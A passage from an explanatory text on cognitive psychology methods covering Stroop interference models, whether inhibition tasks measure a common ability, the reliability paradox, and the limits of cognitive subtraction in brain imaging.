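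When the instruction is to name the colour, blue ink raises activation in the colour pathway from 0.50 to 0.82, giving 0.32 units of evidence for "blue". The instruction doesn't boost the word pathway, but the word RED still raises activation there from 0.02 to 0.18, giving 0.16 units for "red". The word therefore cancels about half of the evidence from the ink, and the network takes longer to answer. When the instruction is to read, the word supplies 0.42 units and the ink only 0.06, so conflicting ink makes little difference. Stroop found the same asymmetry between naming and reading. In the full model, a matching word also speeds naming less than a conflicting word slows it, because activation levels off when both pathways support the same answer.

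Large interference in such a network can arise without poor inhibition or poor control. In the simplified version, halving the boost from 4 to 2 lets the word cancel nearly two-thirds of the evidence from the ink. Raising the strength of the word from 2.5 to about 2.7 has almost the same effect. A person who keeps the instructions less firmly in mind could therefore get a similar score to someone who reads slightly more fluently.

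According to the 1990 model, common words should interfere more than rare words because they have stronger connections, but Burt repeatedly found the opposite. To explain this result, Mahon and others have proposed a different kind of account, in which a word automatically enters a store of speech ready for pronunciation and people must remove it before they can say the colour. In this account, rare words interfere more because they take longer to reach the store, so people remove them later.

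*The Stroop Effect Occurs at Multiple Points Along a Cascade of Control* (Banich, 2019) reports brain imaging in which regions that process the word were more active in conflicting than in neutral trials. This is another difficulty for the idea that people simply give less weight to the word, because the word's identity should then make little difference to brain activity. Researchers could reproduce the pattern by adding to the model both a general concept of colour and links between each ink colour and its name. When they removed either addition, the model no longer fitted the results.

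### The case for attention and perception

In *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception*, Algom and Chajut (2019) argue that explanations based on conflict and control fail to account for major Stroop findings. They favour what they call data-driven selective attention, in which features of the display determine how strongly people attend to the word.

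The Stroop effect depends partly on how easily people can tell the words apart compared with the colours. In most versions of the task, the words are easier. When Melara and Mounts made the words smaller, so that both were equally easy to tell apart, the effect disappeared or reversed.

The size of the Stroop effect also depends on how well the word predicts the colour. Suppose an experiment uses four colours and has 48 matching and 48 conflicting trials. The word RED appears 24 times, 12 times in red and 4 times in each of the other colours. Someone who guessed the ink from the word would be right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time by chance. Participants therefore have a reason to use the word, despite instructions to ignore it. To remove the correlation, the experimenter would have to reduce the matching trials to a quarter of the total. Dishon-Berkovits and Algom removed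 such correlations and found a substantially smaller Stroop effect.

These results are strong evidence against treating the score as a fixed measure of a person's ability to inhibit or control responses, because an experimenter can change the score by altering the size of the letters or the mix of trials. They are weaker evidence against the idea that people use control at all. In a network like that of Cohen and colleagues, smaller letters would weaken the input from the word while the instructions would still boost the processing of the colour, and both can affect the same response time.

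### Brain activity in different versions of the task

Banich thinks brain imaging can help locate interference because a response time combines the results of every step. In one comparison, participants watched for a particular colour while ignoring either words or objects. Regions in the lateral prefrontal cortex were more active in conflicting trials than in neutral ones when participants ignored words, but not when they ignored objects in unusual colours, such as a red frog. People read words more automatically than they identify colours, and they identify colours more automatically than they identify the objects in this experiment. Banich concludes that the prefrontal regions help people follow instructions when a more automatic process competes.

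Banich proposes that lateral prefrontal regions first favour the relevant information, and regions nearer the middle of the brain then help to select and check the response. If the early steps work well, the later ones have less to do. On this account, interference has no single location, and she suggests that the design of the task may largely determine where it occurs. For example, she notes that her own studies used key presses and so may have involved less competition between responses than studies using speech.

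A 2024 meta-analysis tested how much such choices matter by pooling 133 brain-imaging experiments from 115 studies, all comparing conflicting trials with matching or neutral ones. Most used colour words, while others asked people to judge, for example, the expression on a face with an emotional word printed across it, or the number of digits on a screen. Colour words, emotional faces and the remaining materials consistently activated only two areas in common, one in the posterior medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and one in the right anterior insula, folded beneath the surface of the brain. Both belong to a network active in many demanding tasks, so even this shared activity is not specific to Stroop interference.

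Activity in other areas varied with the material. Colour words produced more consistent activity in the left lateral prefrontal cortex than the other versions did, and faces did so in part of the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. Activity also depended on the order of trials: it was mainly on the left side of the brain when experimenters grouped conflicting trials together, but stronger and on both sides when they mixed the trials.

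Response times did not show the same differences. Across the experiments that reported enough data, people were slower on conflicting trials by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. The average effect was larger for colour words (0.78) than for emotional faces (0.41). In the colour-word versions, neither the order of trials nor the choice of matching or neutral trials as the comparison reliably changed the size of the effect. Two laboratories could therefore report similar delays on a "Stroop task" while finding different patterns of brain activity.

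Some of the variation in brain activity may reflect longer response times rather than conflict itself. Most of the comparisons were also between separate studies that differed in other ways, and the category of remaining materials mixed several tasks. But the differences are large enough to matter in a clinic. For example, a version of the task that groups conflicting trials together might be less likely to reveal problems caused by damage to the right side of the brain.

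## Whether tasks that share a name measure the same ability

The Stroop task is one of several that psychologists use to measure inhibition. In the flanker task, people report which way a central arrow points while ignoring the arrows around it. In the stop-signal task, they press a key for each shape they see, unless they hear a tone. In the antisaccade task, they look away from a sudden flash. Researchers often call all four "inhibition tasks" and treat a result from one as evidence about the others.

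If two tasks measure the same ability, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other. To check this, researchers give both tasks to the same people and calculate the correlation between the scores, which is 1 when the scores rise together perfectly and 0 when they show no such tendency. But scores on nearly all mental tests correlate to some extent. A correlation between two inhibition tasks is therefore good evidence of a common ability only if it is higher than their correlations with tasks for other abilities, as Rey-Mermet, Haaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *How can we achieve a good measurement of attentional control?*

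### Task impurity and the factor model

Task impurity means that a task score reflects several processes besides the one researchers want to measure. A flanker score, for instance, also depends on how quickly someone sees the arrows, chooses a key and moves a finger, and on how much they care about avoiding mistakes.

The factor model expresses this as an equation. A person's score on a task, counted from the average score, is

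score = *L*₁*A*₁ + *L*₂*A*₂ + … + noise.

Here *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the person's levels of different abilities. *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are the task's loadings, or how strongly the score depends on each ability. Noise covers chance variation and anything that affects only this task. A pure task would have only one loading above zero.

Suppose all scores and abilities have a standard deviation of 1 and the abilities are unrelated to one another. If a second task has loadings *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on, then

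correlation between the tasks = *L*₁*M*₁ + *L*₂*M*₂ + …

As an invented example, if two tasks each have a loading of 0.5 on inhibition and 0.6 on general speed, they will correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.61. More than half of that correlation comes from speed. If they shared only speed, they would still correlate at 0.36.

Researchers see only the scores and must infer the loadings and abilities from them. In exploratory factor analysis, they look for a small number of factors, or estimated abilities, that would produce the observed correlations. In confirmatory factor analysis, they decide beforehand which tasks should load on which factor and then check how well that model fits the data. In both cases, they name each factor after whatever they think its tasks have in common. They could easily call a factor "inhibition" when it mostly reflects speed, unless they also included tasks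 that need speed but little inhibition.

### Updating, shifting and inhibition

In 2000 Akira Miyake and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis to study executive functions, the abilities people use to control their thoughts and actions. They expected to find three: shifting between tasks, updating working memory, and inhibiting habitual responses. *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* reports that they gave 137 young adults nine tasks, three for each ability. The inhibition tasks were the Stroop, antisaccade and stop-signal tasks.

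A three-factor model fitted the scores best. According to *Binet's Error*, the factors correlated with one another at between 0.42 and 0.63, so people who were good at one tended to be good at the others, with many exceptions. Psychologists call this pattern the unity and diversity of executive functions.

*Bilingual advantages in executive functioning* reports that the tasks had loadings of 0.40 to 0.71 on their own factors. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in scores that the factor accounts for, here between 16 and 50 per cent. So even in this influential study, about half or more of the variation in each task's scores came from something other than the ability the task was meant to measure.

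Miyake and colleagues also used the factors to interpret more complicated tasks. In card sorting, people with lower shifting scores were more likely to keep using a rule after it had changed, and adding the other two factors did not improve the prediction of these errors. The errors may therefore measure shifting better than overall performance on the task does.

Miyake and Naomi Friedman later reanalysed the data, adding a factor common to all nine tasks. Updating and shifting remained as separate factors, but inhibition did not. They concluded that inhibition tasks draw on a general ability that every executive function requires. But scores on different inhibition tasks usually do not correlate well with one another, although they should if the tasks are good measures of that ability.

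Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer (2018), in *Should we stop thinking about inhibition?*, gave eleven inhibition tasks to younger and older adults. Each task ranked people fairly consistently from one part of its trials to another, but scores on different tasks correlated only weakly. The researchers could fit a model with two factors, one for stopping habitual responses and one for ignoring distractions, but it accounted for little of the variation. Older adults did worse on the first factor and better on the second, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that inhibition declines with age.

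Rey-Mermet, Haaf and colleagues describe other studies in which inhibition scores failed to load on a common factor, and many in which only one or two tasks had high loadings. If only one task loads highly, the factor called "inhibition" reflects little more than performance on that task. In task-switching, by contrast, the extra time people need when the task changes correlates substantially across several versions of the procedure, and a single factor can represent what the versions have in common.

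### The n-back and complex span tasks

The same question applies to working memory. Besides the n-back, researchers often measure it with complex span tasks, in which people remember items while doing something else. In operation span, for example, people alternate between checking a sum and seeing a word, then try to recall all the words in order.

Poldrack and Yarkoni cite a 2007 study by Michael Kane and colleagues as a reason to doubt that the n-back measures working memory. Kane and colleagues found that n-back and operation span scores correlated only weakly, and that each helped predict reasoning test scores independently of the other. The correlation may be weak because people can answer some n-back trials by sensing that an item is familiar, whereas in operation span they have to recall the words. Consistent with this, n-back participants often wrongly pressed the key for an item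 that had appeared recently but in the wrong position.

In 2009 Florian Schmiedek and colleagues found a stronger relationship by using several tasks of each kind. They estimated one factor from complex span tasks and another from the n-back and similar updating tasks, and the two factors correlated almost perfectly. The two results can both be correct. If the n-back and operation span each have a loading of 0.5 on working memory and share nothing else, they will correlate at only 0.25. Either task alone would then be a poor way to rank people by working memory, but a combination of many tasks could work well.

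Updating is less clearly a separate ability. In most updating tasks, people must keep information in mind as well as replace it. Frischkorn and others compared versions of the same tasks with and without updating and found that only a small part of what the updating tasks had in common reflected updating itself. The updating factor of Miyake and colleagues may therefore be largely working memory under another name, which would make the distinction partly a jangle error. The evidence is better for a narrower ability, removing outdated items from memory. People who do this quickly in one version of a task designed to isolate it tend to do it quickly in other versions.

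### Tasks and questionnaires about self-regulation

Psychologists also use questionnaires to measure some constructs, such as self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour for the sake of long-term goals. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, gave 522 people 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires online. They included measures of other things, such as personality and working memory, to see whether self-regulation was distinct from them. They calculated 193 scores for each person, 129 of them from tasks.

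In one study, task scores correlated only weakly with questionnaire scores, even though some of the tasks and questionnaires were supposed to measure the same thing, such as impulsivity. The researchers could not predict a task score even from all the questionnaire scores together, or a questionnaire score from all the task scores. They therefore analysed the two kinds separately and found five factors for the tasks and twelve for the questionnaires.

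One of the tasks was a fishing game that researchers often use to measure risk-taking. Players earn money for each catch but lose their winnings for the round if they hook the wrong fish. Scores on this game were unrelated to how willing people said they were to take risks, but they were related to scores on working memory and decision-making tasks, perhaps because good players work out the odds.

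The wide range of measures also affected how Eisenberg and colleagues interpreted the stop-signal task. Psychologists use this task to estimate how long people need to stop a response, and treat a short stopping time as a sign of good inhibition. In the study, stopping times loaded on the same factor as estimates of how long people take to see a stimulus and press a key. Eisenberg and colleagues think they would probably have found a separate factor for stopping times, and called it response inhibition, if they had left out those other estimates.

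### Noise and the reliability paradox

Weak correlations could mean that the tasks measure different abilities, but the main alternative explanation is poor measurement. If chance has a large influence on two scores, they will correlate weakly even when both tasks measure the same ability.

Part of the problem is that researchers use the word "reliable" in two ways. Experimenters call an effect reliable if it appears in nearly every study. Researchers who study differences between people call a score reliable if it ranks people in roughly the same order each time they take the test. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, argue that tasks that are reliable in the first sense are often unreliable in the second.

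Leaving aside changes that affect everyone between sessions, such as practice, the second kind of reliability is

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance from noise).

Suppose a conflict task slows people by 60 milliseconds on average. The true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, and noise adds a standard deviation of 15. The reliability is 100 / (100 + 225), or about 0.31, so the scores are poor evidence of who has the larger effect. But the average effect in a group of fifty people would have a standard error of only about 2.5 milliseconds, and almost any experiment of that size would detect it. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds instead, the same noise would leave a reliability of 0.8. Smaller differences between people therefore make the average effect more dependable but make it harder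 to rank individuals.

Hedge and colleagues tested students twice, three weeks apart. In two groups of about fifty, the reliability of the congruency effect in response times was 0.60 and 0.66 for the Stroop task and 0.40 and 0.57 for the flanker task. In a third group of about forty, the researchers measured people's tendency to respond faster to a large letter than to the small letters that form it. The average effect was strong and similar in both sessions, but the estimated reliability of individual differences in the effect was zero.

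Subtracting one score from another often makes reliability worse. Suppose response times on matching and conflicting trials each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.8, with a variance of 1 each. The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. Noise contributes 0.1 to each score and does not cancel, so 0.2 of the 0.4 is noise and the difference has a reliability of only 0.5. In general, if both scores have the same variance and the same reliability *r*, and they correlate at *c*, then

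reliability of the difference = (*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Subtracting response times on matching trials from those on mismatching trials removes what the two scores share, such as general speed, which is usually where people differ most. In Hedge and colleagues' first group, the resulting flanker congruency effects contained less noise than response times on matching trials (a standard error of 15 milliseconds for one person's score, compared with 24). But the effects were less reliable (0.40 compared with 0.74), because people differed much less in their congruency effects than in their overall speed.

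Charles Spearman worked out early in the twentieth century how unreliable scores weaken a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score).

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 between them will appear, on average, as 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3. Weaker correlations need larger studies to detect them. Hedge and colleagues cite an estimate that fMRI activity in a single voxel has an average reliability of about 0.5. A researcher would need 123 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between such activity and a task score with the same reliability. Few imaging studies had that many participants when Hedge and colleagues wrote.

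Researchers can estimate the true correlation between two measures by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. When Hedge and colleagues did this for their own tasks, the correlation between stopping times and errors in another task that requires people to withhold a key press rose from 0.52 to 0.90, which suggests that these two measure nearly the same thing. The correlation between the Stroop and flanker effects rose only from 0.14 to 0.25, and that between the Stroop effect and stopping times went from −0.06 to −0.11. These estimates are rough, since there were only about a hundred participants, but they do not suggest that all the tasks depend strongly on one ability and only look weakly related because of noise.

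Noise does not fully explain the results of Eisenberg and colleagues either. When 150 of their participants repeated the tasks and questionnaires, average reliability was 0.45 for task scores and 0.80 for questionnaires. Combining many tasks into five factors averaged out much of the noise and raised reliability to about 0.8. But the task factors still accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in outcomes such as drinking, smoking, income and mental health, compared with about 10 per cent for the questionnaire factors. The questionnaires may have had an unfair advantage, because participants reported the outcomes themselves and someone who drinks heavily may describe themselves as impulsive for that reason.

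Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that self-regulation is not a coherent construct. Their results are strong evidence that researchers cannot substitute these tasks for the questionnaires, or the reverse, but weaker evidence that nothing unites the ways people pursue long-term goals, because short online tasks may be too artificial to reveal a connection.

### More trials, better models and newer tasks

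Collecting more data is the most direct way to reduce noise. Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues have suggested 800 trials per condition for each person, far more than most studies use. Longer tasks produce more reliable scores, but according to Rey-Mermet, Haaf and colleagues, most correlations between tasks have remained below 0.30. Very long tasks may also measure something different, since people who have practised for hours may need less control.

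Other researchers use hierarchical models, which analyse every trial instead of each person's average. These models estimate how much one person's responses vary from trial to trial, how much people differ from one another, and how these differences correlate across tasks. They also estimate how much uncertainty remains after correcting for noise. When Rouder and colleagues applied this method in 2023, the correlations between tasks were low but very imprecise. They concluded that nobody could tell whether the correlations were low because of noise or because the tasks lacked a common ability.

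In 2025 Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer combined a hierarchical model with a diffusion model, which assumes that people gather evidence until they have enough to answer. Researchers can use response times and errors to estimate how fast someone gathers evidence, how much they require before answering, and how long they spend on seeing and moving. This separates people who are slow because they are cautious from people who are slowed by the conflict in the task. The resulting correlations were fairly precise but still low, and the researchers found no well-fitting model with a consistent factor for attentional control, the ability to keep to a goal despite distraction. They concluded that the tasks really have little in common.

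Christopher Draheim and colleagues found much higher correlations between tasks, and a clear common factor, when they stopped subtracting one condition's score from another's. Their tasks gave people less time after each correct answer and more after each error, and the score was the time limit each person settled at. But such a score also reflects general speed. In a 2024 study by Löffler and others, scores from the more demanding trials alone also formed a factor, but performance on simple choice tasks accounted for it completely.

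Supporters of a common ability can reply that people may need some attentional control even on matching trials, if only to keep the instructions in mind, so subtracting those trials would remove part of what the researchers want to measure. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much control people use on matching trials, which researchers cannot determine from correlations between scores. Some difference scores are still reliable, such as task-switching scores, whose median reliability across studies is 0.82.

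Researchers have designed newer tasks to make people differ more in the effect itself. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, Kucina and colleagues (2023) changed the flanker task so that people had more reason to process the distracting information. They did the same with a combination of the Stroop task and the Simon task, in which people must ignore where on the screen something appears. Both versions gave reliable scores in fewer than 100 trials.

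In *Quality over quantity*, Moretti, Koch and colleagues (2025) increased reliability by concentrating on high-conflict trials. Correlations between their two measures ranged from 0.11 to 0.66, depending on how they increased the conflict and which score they used. The highest values are well above those in most earlier studies, but a correlation between only two measures cannot show whether a wider set of tasks measures the same ability.

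A more reliable task may still not measure what researchers want it to measure. In the AX-CPT, people see a series of letters and give a special response to X only when it follows A, so they can prepare as soon as they see the A. A 2026 preprint by Kempkens and Rey-Mermet, listed in UniDistance Suisse's *The current challenge in attentional-control research*, found that scores from this task were mostly reliable and shared variance, but were not valid enough as measures of attentional control.

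### Shared processes without correlated scores

Two tasks can involve the same mental process even if people's scores on them do not correlate. In the factor model, an ability contributes to correlations only if people differ in it. If everyone were nearly equally able to stop a response, they could all use that ability in both tasks, but it would have little effect on who scored higher. Scores may also correlate when the tasks involve different processes, for instance because motivated participants try harder at both.

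Researchers can look for a shared process more directly by combining two tasks. Hedge and colleagues describe an experiment by Verbruggen and others in which people named the ink colours of words in a Stroop task and sometimes heard a signal to stop. They took longer to stop on conflicting trials than on neutral ones, which suggests that handling conflict and stopping a response draw on overlapping processes. In Hedge and colleagues' own data, however, people's scores on the two tasks were almost uncorrelated.

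Correlations between tasks matter more directly when researchers use a score to describe a person or a group. *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology* criticizes clinical studies that draw conclusions about executive function in general from a single task, often a different one in each study. Patients who do badly on the Stroop task may perform normally on the flanker task. Unreliable scores also make differences between groups look smaller, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) points out. A study may therefore find no impairment in patients because its task doesn't measure the ability they have trouble with, or because the task has too few trials to give reliable scores.

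## What a single task comparison can and cannot identify

Because every task involves several processes, researchers often try to isolate one of them by subtraction. They choose two tasks that seem to differ in a single step and attribute any difference in response time or brain activity to that step.

The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders introduced this method in the 1860s to measure how long mental steps take. *Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015) quotes his plan to "interpose into the process of physiological time some new components of mental action" and see how much longer people took. In one experiment, people signalled with the right hand for a red light and with the left for a white one. According to *Physiology and Pathology of the Brain and Nervous System*, an early account of his results, having to tell the colours apart and choose a hand added 0.154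 seconds to the response.

Donders got different results with other materials. Having to choose added 0.166 seconds when people named whichever of two letters they saw, but only 0.056 seconds when they repeated whichever of two vowels they heard. Both tasks offered two alternatives, so either choosing takes a different time in each or adding the choice also changed something else.

Donders's calculation assumes that adding a step to a task leaves the other steps unchanged, an assumption psychologists now call pure insertion. Suppose, with invented times, that someone who knows in advance which hand to use takes 0.20 seconds to see a light and 0.10 to move, for a total of 0.30. In the choice task, they still take 0.20 seconds to see the light and need 0.10 to choose a hand, but moving takes 0.15 because they could not prepare the movement, so the total is 0.45. Subtraction gives 0.15 seconds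 for choosing, although choosing took only 0.10.

### Subtraction in brain imaging

In 1988 Steven Petersen and colleagues applied the method to positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer to follow blood flow in the brain. Participants looked at a fixed point, looked at nouns, read nouns aloud, or named a use for each noun, such as "eat" for "cake". The researchers subtracted the activity in each task from the activity in the next. They attributed the difference between reading nouns aloud and looking at them to producing speech, and the difference between naming a use and reading aloud to processing meaning.

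*Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (Sternberg, 2003) sets out three hypotheses behind a subtraction of this kind. The simpler task uses process *a*, the other task uses *a* and *b*, and the two processes add their contributions to the measurement. If all three are true, the difference measures *b*. But any two measurements have a difference, so finding one is no evidence for the hypotheses. For example, the third hypothesis could fail if the signal rises only with the logarithm of nerve-cell activity. Researchers who knew this could convert the signal before subtracting, but they could not learn it from the subtraction itself.

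Karl Friston and Cathy Price, who helped to develop these methods, later wrote in *Modules and brain mapping* that their "first misconception" was that researchers could attribute the extra brain activity to the added process.

### Evidence against pure insertion

Poldrack and Yarkoni think that pure insertion is false in many cases, perhaps most. They imagine comparing people watching a series of images with people who also press a button whenever a new image appears. The difference is supposed to show how people plan and make a movement, but people who have to respond will probably watch more closely for changes, so the instruction also affects how they see.

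In a 1997 imaging study by Jennings and others, people judged either the meaning of words or their letters, and answered by clicking a mouse, speaking or silently thinking of the answer. The difference in brain activity between the two judgements depended on how people answered. This contradicts pure insertion, the assumption that adding a mental process to a task leaves the other processes unchanged.

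In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996), Friston and others tested the assumption with a factorial design, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another. The factors were recognizing an object and retrieving a name. The invented numbers below reproduce the pattern they found in the inferotemporal cortex, on the lower side of the temporal lobe.

| Activity | Coloured shapes | Objects | Objects minus shapes |
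|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Naming | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| Naming minus viewing | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Retrieving a name adds no activity when people name the colour of a shape. If retrieval were a separate step that left recognition unchanged, naming an object should produce 12 units of activity, the same as viewing it. Naming an object instead produces 5 more units. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Researchers who compared only naming objects with viewing objects would also have found the 5 units, but they could have concluded that the region retrieves names whatever people are naming.

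Friston and others infer that the region helps to retrieve names when people name objects. Another possible explanation is that people look more carefully at an object they have to name, since telling a dog from a wolf takes more detail than telling an animal from a blob. Both explanations contradict pure insertion. A supporter of pure insertion could reply that finding an object's name is a different and harder step than finding one of a few colour names, so the experiment did not add the same step to both columns.

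### Varying the amount of one process

Researchers can instead keep the task the same and vary how much of a process it requires. In Saul Sternberg's memory task, participants memorize a short list of digits, see one more digit and report whether it was on the list. Researchers make the list longer and look for brain regions whose activity rises with its length. They must assume what Poldrack calls pure modulation, meaning that a longer list changes only the load on memory.

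Poldrack and Yarkoni doubt this assumption too. People may concentrate harder on a longer list, and some may become upset because they cannot remember it. Suppose that lists of two, four and six digits require one, two and three units of effort. A region that responds only to effort will show the same straight-line increase as a region that responds only to memory load. Adding lists of three and five digits will not distinguish the two regions if effort still rises in proportion to list length.

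Matching the conditions on difficulty is also hard. If researchers made the digits in short lists fainter until people took as long over them as over long lists, the conditions would differ in how hard the digits are to see. To separate effort from load, researchers need trials in which one changes without the other. For instance, they could offer a bonus for some lists of the same length, but they would still have to show that the bonus did not change how people memorized the digits.

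### One equation with several unknowns

Even if pure insertion were true, a single contrast would usually leave several explanations open. Let a contrast's demand on a process be how much more one condition uses that process than the other does. If contributions add up, a region's response to the contrast is the sum, over all processes, of the demand on each process times the strength of the region's response to it:

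response = *D*₁*S*₁ + *D*₂*S*₂ + *D*₃*S*₃ + …

Here *D*₁ is the contrast's demand on process 1 and *S*₁ is how strongly the region responds to that process. The researchers measure the response on the left, assume the demands, and want to know the strengths.

Suppose researchers compare naming the ink of conflicting colour words with naming the colour of squares. The words add conflict and reading, and people also take longer over them. If the contrast demands one unit of each and the region's response is 3, then

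conflict + reading + time = 3.

The region might respond only to conflict, with a strength of 3. It might also respond to conflict, reading and time with a strength of 1 each, or to reading with a strength of 1 and time with a strength of 2. Scanning more people would measure the total of 3 more precisely but would not rule out any of these answers. Statisticians say that the strengths are not identified, because more than one set of values fits the data perfectly.

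Two further contrasts can settle the question. One uses the Simon task, where the stimulus's position is irrelevant to the answer, and compares trials in which that position conflicts with the side of the correct response with trials in which it matches. The other compares a hard visual judgement, such as which of two nearly equal lines is longer, with an easy one.

| Contrast | Conflict | Reading | Time on task | Region's response |
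|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Simon | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hard minus easy visual judgement | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The visual judgement involves only extra time, so the region responds to time with a strength of 2. The Simon contrast involves conflict as well as extra time but produces the same response, so the strength for conflict is 2 − 2 = 0. The Stroop response of 3 therefore leaves 3 − 0 − 2 = 1 for reading. The region is active in both the Stroop and Simon tasks, but it does not respond to conflict.

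This answer depends on the zero for conflict in the bottom row. When two lines are nearly equal, people may feel drawn to both answers, and a psychologist could reasonably count that as conflict. The demands of the visual judgement would then be (1, 0, 1), the same as those of the Simon contrast. Both rows would give the equation

conflict + time = 2.

Researchers could still find that the strength for reading is 1, but they could not separate the effects of conflict and time. Conflict and time strengths of 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 2 and 0 would all fit the data.

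Rows that are nearly identical cause almost as much trouble. If the visual judgement demanded 0.9 units of conflict, the equations would again give a strength of 0 for conflict and 2 for time. But if noise raised the measured response to the Simon contrast from 2 to 2.1, the strengths would become 1 for conflict and 1.1 for time. A 5 per cent measurement error would make a region that does not respond to conflict appear to respond to it about as strongly as to time.

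### Where the demands come from

The table of demands is itself a theory of what each task requires. Researchers can check some of it by measuring how much longer people take in one condition than in another. Suppose they find that the Stroop and Simon contrasts each add only half as much time as the visual judgement. Replacing the 1 for time with 0.5 in those two rows gives strengths of 1 for conflict, 1 for reading and 2 for time. The brain data are unchanged, but researchers would now conclude that the region responds to conflict.

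Researchers have no comparable measure of conflict or reading, so they have to rely on a theory of each task. Psychologists still dispute which kinds of conflict occur in the Stroop task. Researchers could also leave out a process that matters, and then even a table with a unique solution would give the wrong strengths.

Shulman and Rothman (2019), in *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies*, describe a similar set of equations for working memory. Their example has a store for sounds, a store for images and a central process that works on what the stores hold. One task uses all three, while each of two other tasks leaves out one of the stores. Their general equation allows a process to contribute a different amount in each task, so the three equations have seven unknowns, even without counting background activity. Researchers can reduce these to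 three and solve the equations only if they assume that a process contributes the same amount in every task that uses it, which is a form of pure insertion. Without that assumption, adding tasks does not make the equations solvable, because each new task adds one equation and at least one unknown.

Shulman and Rothman would rather drop the mental processes and relate a region's total activity directly to behaviour. They point out that background activity is typically about ten times as large as the increases researchers attribute to mental processes, and that subtraction discards it. Their approach needs no table of demands, but it does not identify which process a region supports, which was the table's purpose.

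The demands also depend on the comparison condition, which researchers often leave out of a study's name. *Apples and oranges* (van Stee, 2025) reviewed imaging studies of self-reflection. In most of them, participants had a few seconds to judge whether an adjective such as "patient" described them. Some researchers subtracted activity during judgements about another person, such as a friend or the president. Others subtracted activity while people counted the adjective's syllables or checked whether it was in capital letters. People can count syllables without thinking about what a word means, so the activity left after this subtraction probably reflects understanding the word as well as thinking about oneself. In four other studies, people reflected freely on their personality, sometimes for up to two minutes. Researchers who pool all these results as "self-reflection" combine contrasts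 with different demands.

### Converging operations and conjunctions

In 1956 Wendell Garner and colleagues recommended testing the same idea with several procedures, each of which rules out a different alternative explanation. They called these procedures converging operations. In the equations, each useful procedure adds a row that is not a combination of the existing rows.

*How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a guide to another way of measuring blood oxygenation in the brain, gives a 1997 study by Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues as a good example. They found a region on the underside of the temporal lobe that responded more to faces than to common objects. They then compared faces with scrambled faces, which contain similar patches of light and dark, with houses, which also require people to look at many members of one category, and with hands, another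 part of the human body. In each comparison, the region responded more to faces. None of the alternative explanations they tested could account for all the results, but processes that faces engage in every comparison, such as recognizing emotion, could still contribute.

Poldrack and Yarkoni think it is still unclear which process explains an activation largely because no single study can include dozens of tasks. Researchers have since tried to overcome this limit by collecting large datasets in which the same people perform many tasks.

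Conjunction analysis applies a similar idea within one study. Researchers choose several pairs of tasks, with the two tasks in each pair differing in the process of interest, and look for regions that respond in every pair. The tasks in a pair can differ in other ways too, so a suitable comparison task is easier to find than for a single subtraction. But the process of interest has to be the only difference that all the pairs share. In the example above, the region responds to both the Stroop and the Simon contrast because both involve extra time. Both also involve conflict, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the region responds to conflict.

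*Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies* (Price, Moore and Friston, 1997) recommends combining conjunctions with a factorial design. The conjunction then shows activity common to the tasks, while the interactions show activity specific to one of them. Researchers still need a theory to say which process the common activity reflects.

### Changing one step at a time

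Sternberg proposes studying one task and changing its steps separately. If one change affects only process *a* and another affects only process *b*, then *a* and *b* are separate parts of the task. Unlike subtraction, this method can fail in an informative way, because a change meant for one process may turn out to affect both.

In an experiment by Smulders and others, people saw a digit that indicated which hand to use. The researchers made the digit harder or easier to read and asked for either one key press or three. They also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Activity over the two sides of the motor cortex begins to differ when someone starts to prepare one hand, so the researchers could divide each response time into the parts before and after that moment.

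| Change | Effect on time before hand preparation | Effect on time after it |
|---|---|---|
| Digit harder to read | 34 ms | 1 ms |
| Three key presses instead of one | 4 ms | 21 ms |

The results suggest that people finish interpreting the digit before they start the movement. But showing that a change has no effect requires precise measurement. With fourteen participants and a standard error of 8 milliseconds, the true effect of extra key presses on the earlier part could be as large as 21 milliseconds, the same as their measured effect on the later part. Sternberg thinks the standard errors in this study are probably overestimated, so the evidence may be stronger than this calculation suggests.

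Brain imaging seldom separates processes so neatly. A region's activity may combine several processes, and researchers then have to examine how the effects of two experimental changes add up. If the effects are additive, two separate processes could each be responding to one change. But Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, objects that additive effects on a single combined measure cannot show whether there is more than one process, because a single process could respond to both changes and add their effects.

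### Disabling the parts of a microprocessor

Researchers can also disable part of the system, instead of comparing two tasks, and see what the system can no longer do. This gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than a brain map does, but the result can be just as hard to describe in terms of functions.

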